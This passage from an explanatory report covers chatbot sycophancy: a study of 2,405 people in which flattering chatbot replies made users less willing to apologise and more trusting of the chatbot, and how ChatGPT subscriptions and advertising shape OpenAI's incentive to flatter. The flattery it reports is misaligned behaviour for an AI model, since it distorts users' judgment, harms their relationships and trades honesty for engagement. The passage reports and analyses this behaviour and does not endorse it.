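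In experiments with 2,405 people, those who had a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot became surer that they were right and less willing to apologise. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more eager to use it again. This is a problem for the argument that people return because a chatbot is useful, since the same flattery that made them less willing to repair a relationship would also have raised the return rate.

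The experiments measured what people intended after one conversation, and the effect may fade or grow with regular use. An earlier study by OpenAI and MIT followed 981 people for a month and found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but this may be because lonely people use it more. The *Science* study also doesn't show how sycophantic models released since March 2026 are.

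### Subscriptions, advertising and the incentive to flatter

When OpenAI released HH, ChatGPT carried no advertisements. Subscribers paid the same monthly fee however much they used it, and heavy users cost more to serve. OpenAI therefore had little reason to lengthen conversations for their own sake, but it had a reason to make people attached enough to renew. It was also competing for users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Turley told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with people and declared a "Code Orange". A linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

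OpenAI introduced advertising in ChatGPT in February 2026, the month it retired GPT-4o. By October, more than 100,000 advertisers were using it, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. At the end of August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported annualized advertising revenue of $1 billion and more than a billion weekly users. The annualized figure rose from $2 billion before the holiday period to $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). That was a seasonal peak and may not last.

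Even at the peak, advertising brought in about $3 a year per weekly user, while a $20 monthly subscription brings in $240. Losing one subscriber would therefore cost OpenAI as much as losing the advertising revenue from 80 average users. On these figures, a revolt by attached subscribers is still a bigger threat than a small fall in free use. But a free user's extra conversation, once only a cost, can now also earn money, which moves OpenAI's incentive closer to Meta's.

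It may not move all the way. OpenAI tells advertisers that people come to ChatGPT with clear goals, such as choosing software or planning a renovation. A company that sells kitchen tiles gains more from a user's short question about grout than from two hours of reassurance after a break-up. But someone who relies on ChatGPT for reassurance may also ask it about tiles.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that OpenAI selects advertisements separately from the system that writes replies, so that a delay in one doesn't hold up the other. The separation may also make it harder for advertisers to influence an answer. But it doesn't reduce flattery, which arises earlier, when OpenAI trains the model and chooses which version to launch.

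PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that in December 2026 OpenAI was telling staff to put short-term revenue ahead of user growth as it prepared to go public. That could reduce the pressure to raise daily use, or increase the pressure to earn more from people who already use ChatGPT heavily. The effect largely depends on which customers supply the revenue. OpenAI also sells to businesses, and a firm that pays for a model to check its contracts wants it to point out mistakes.
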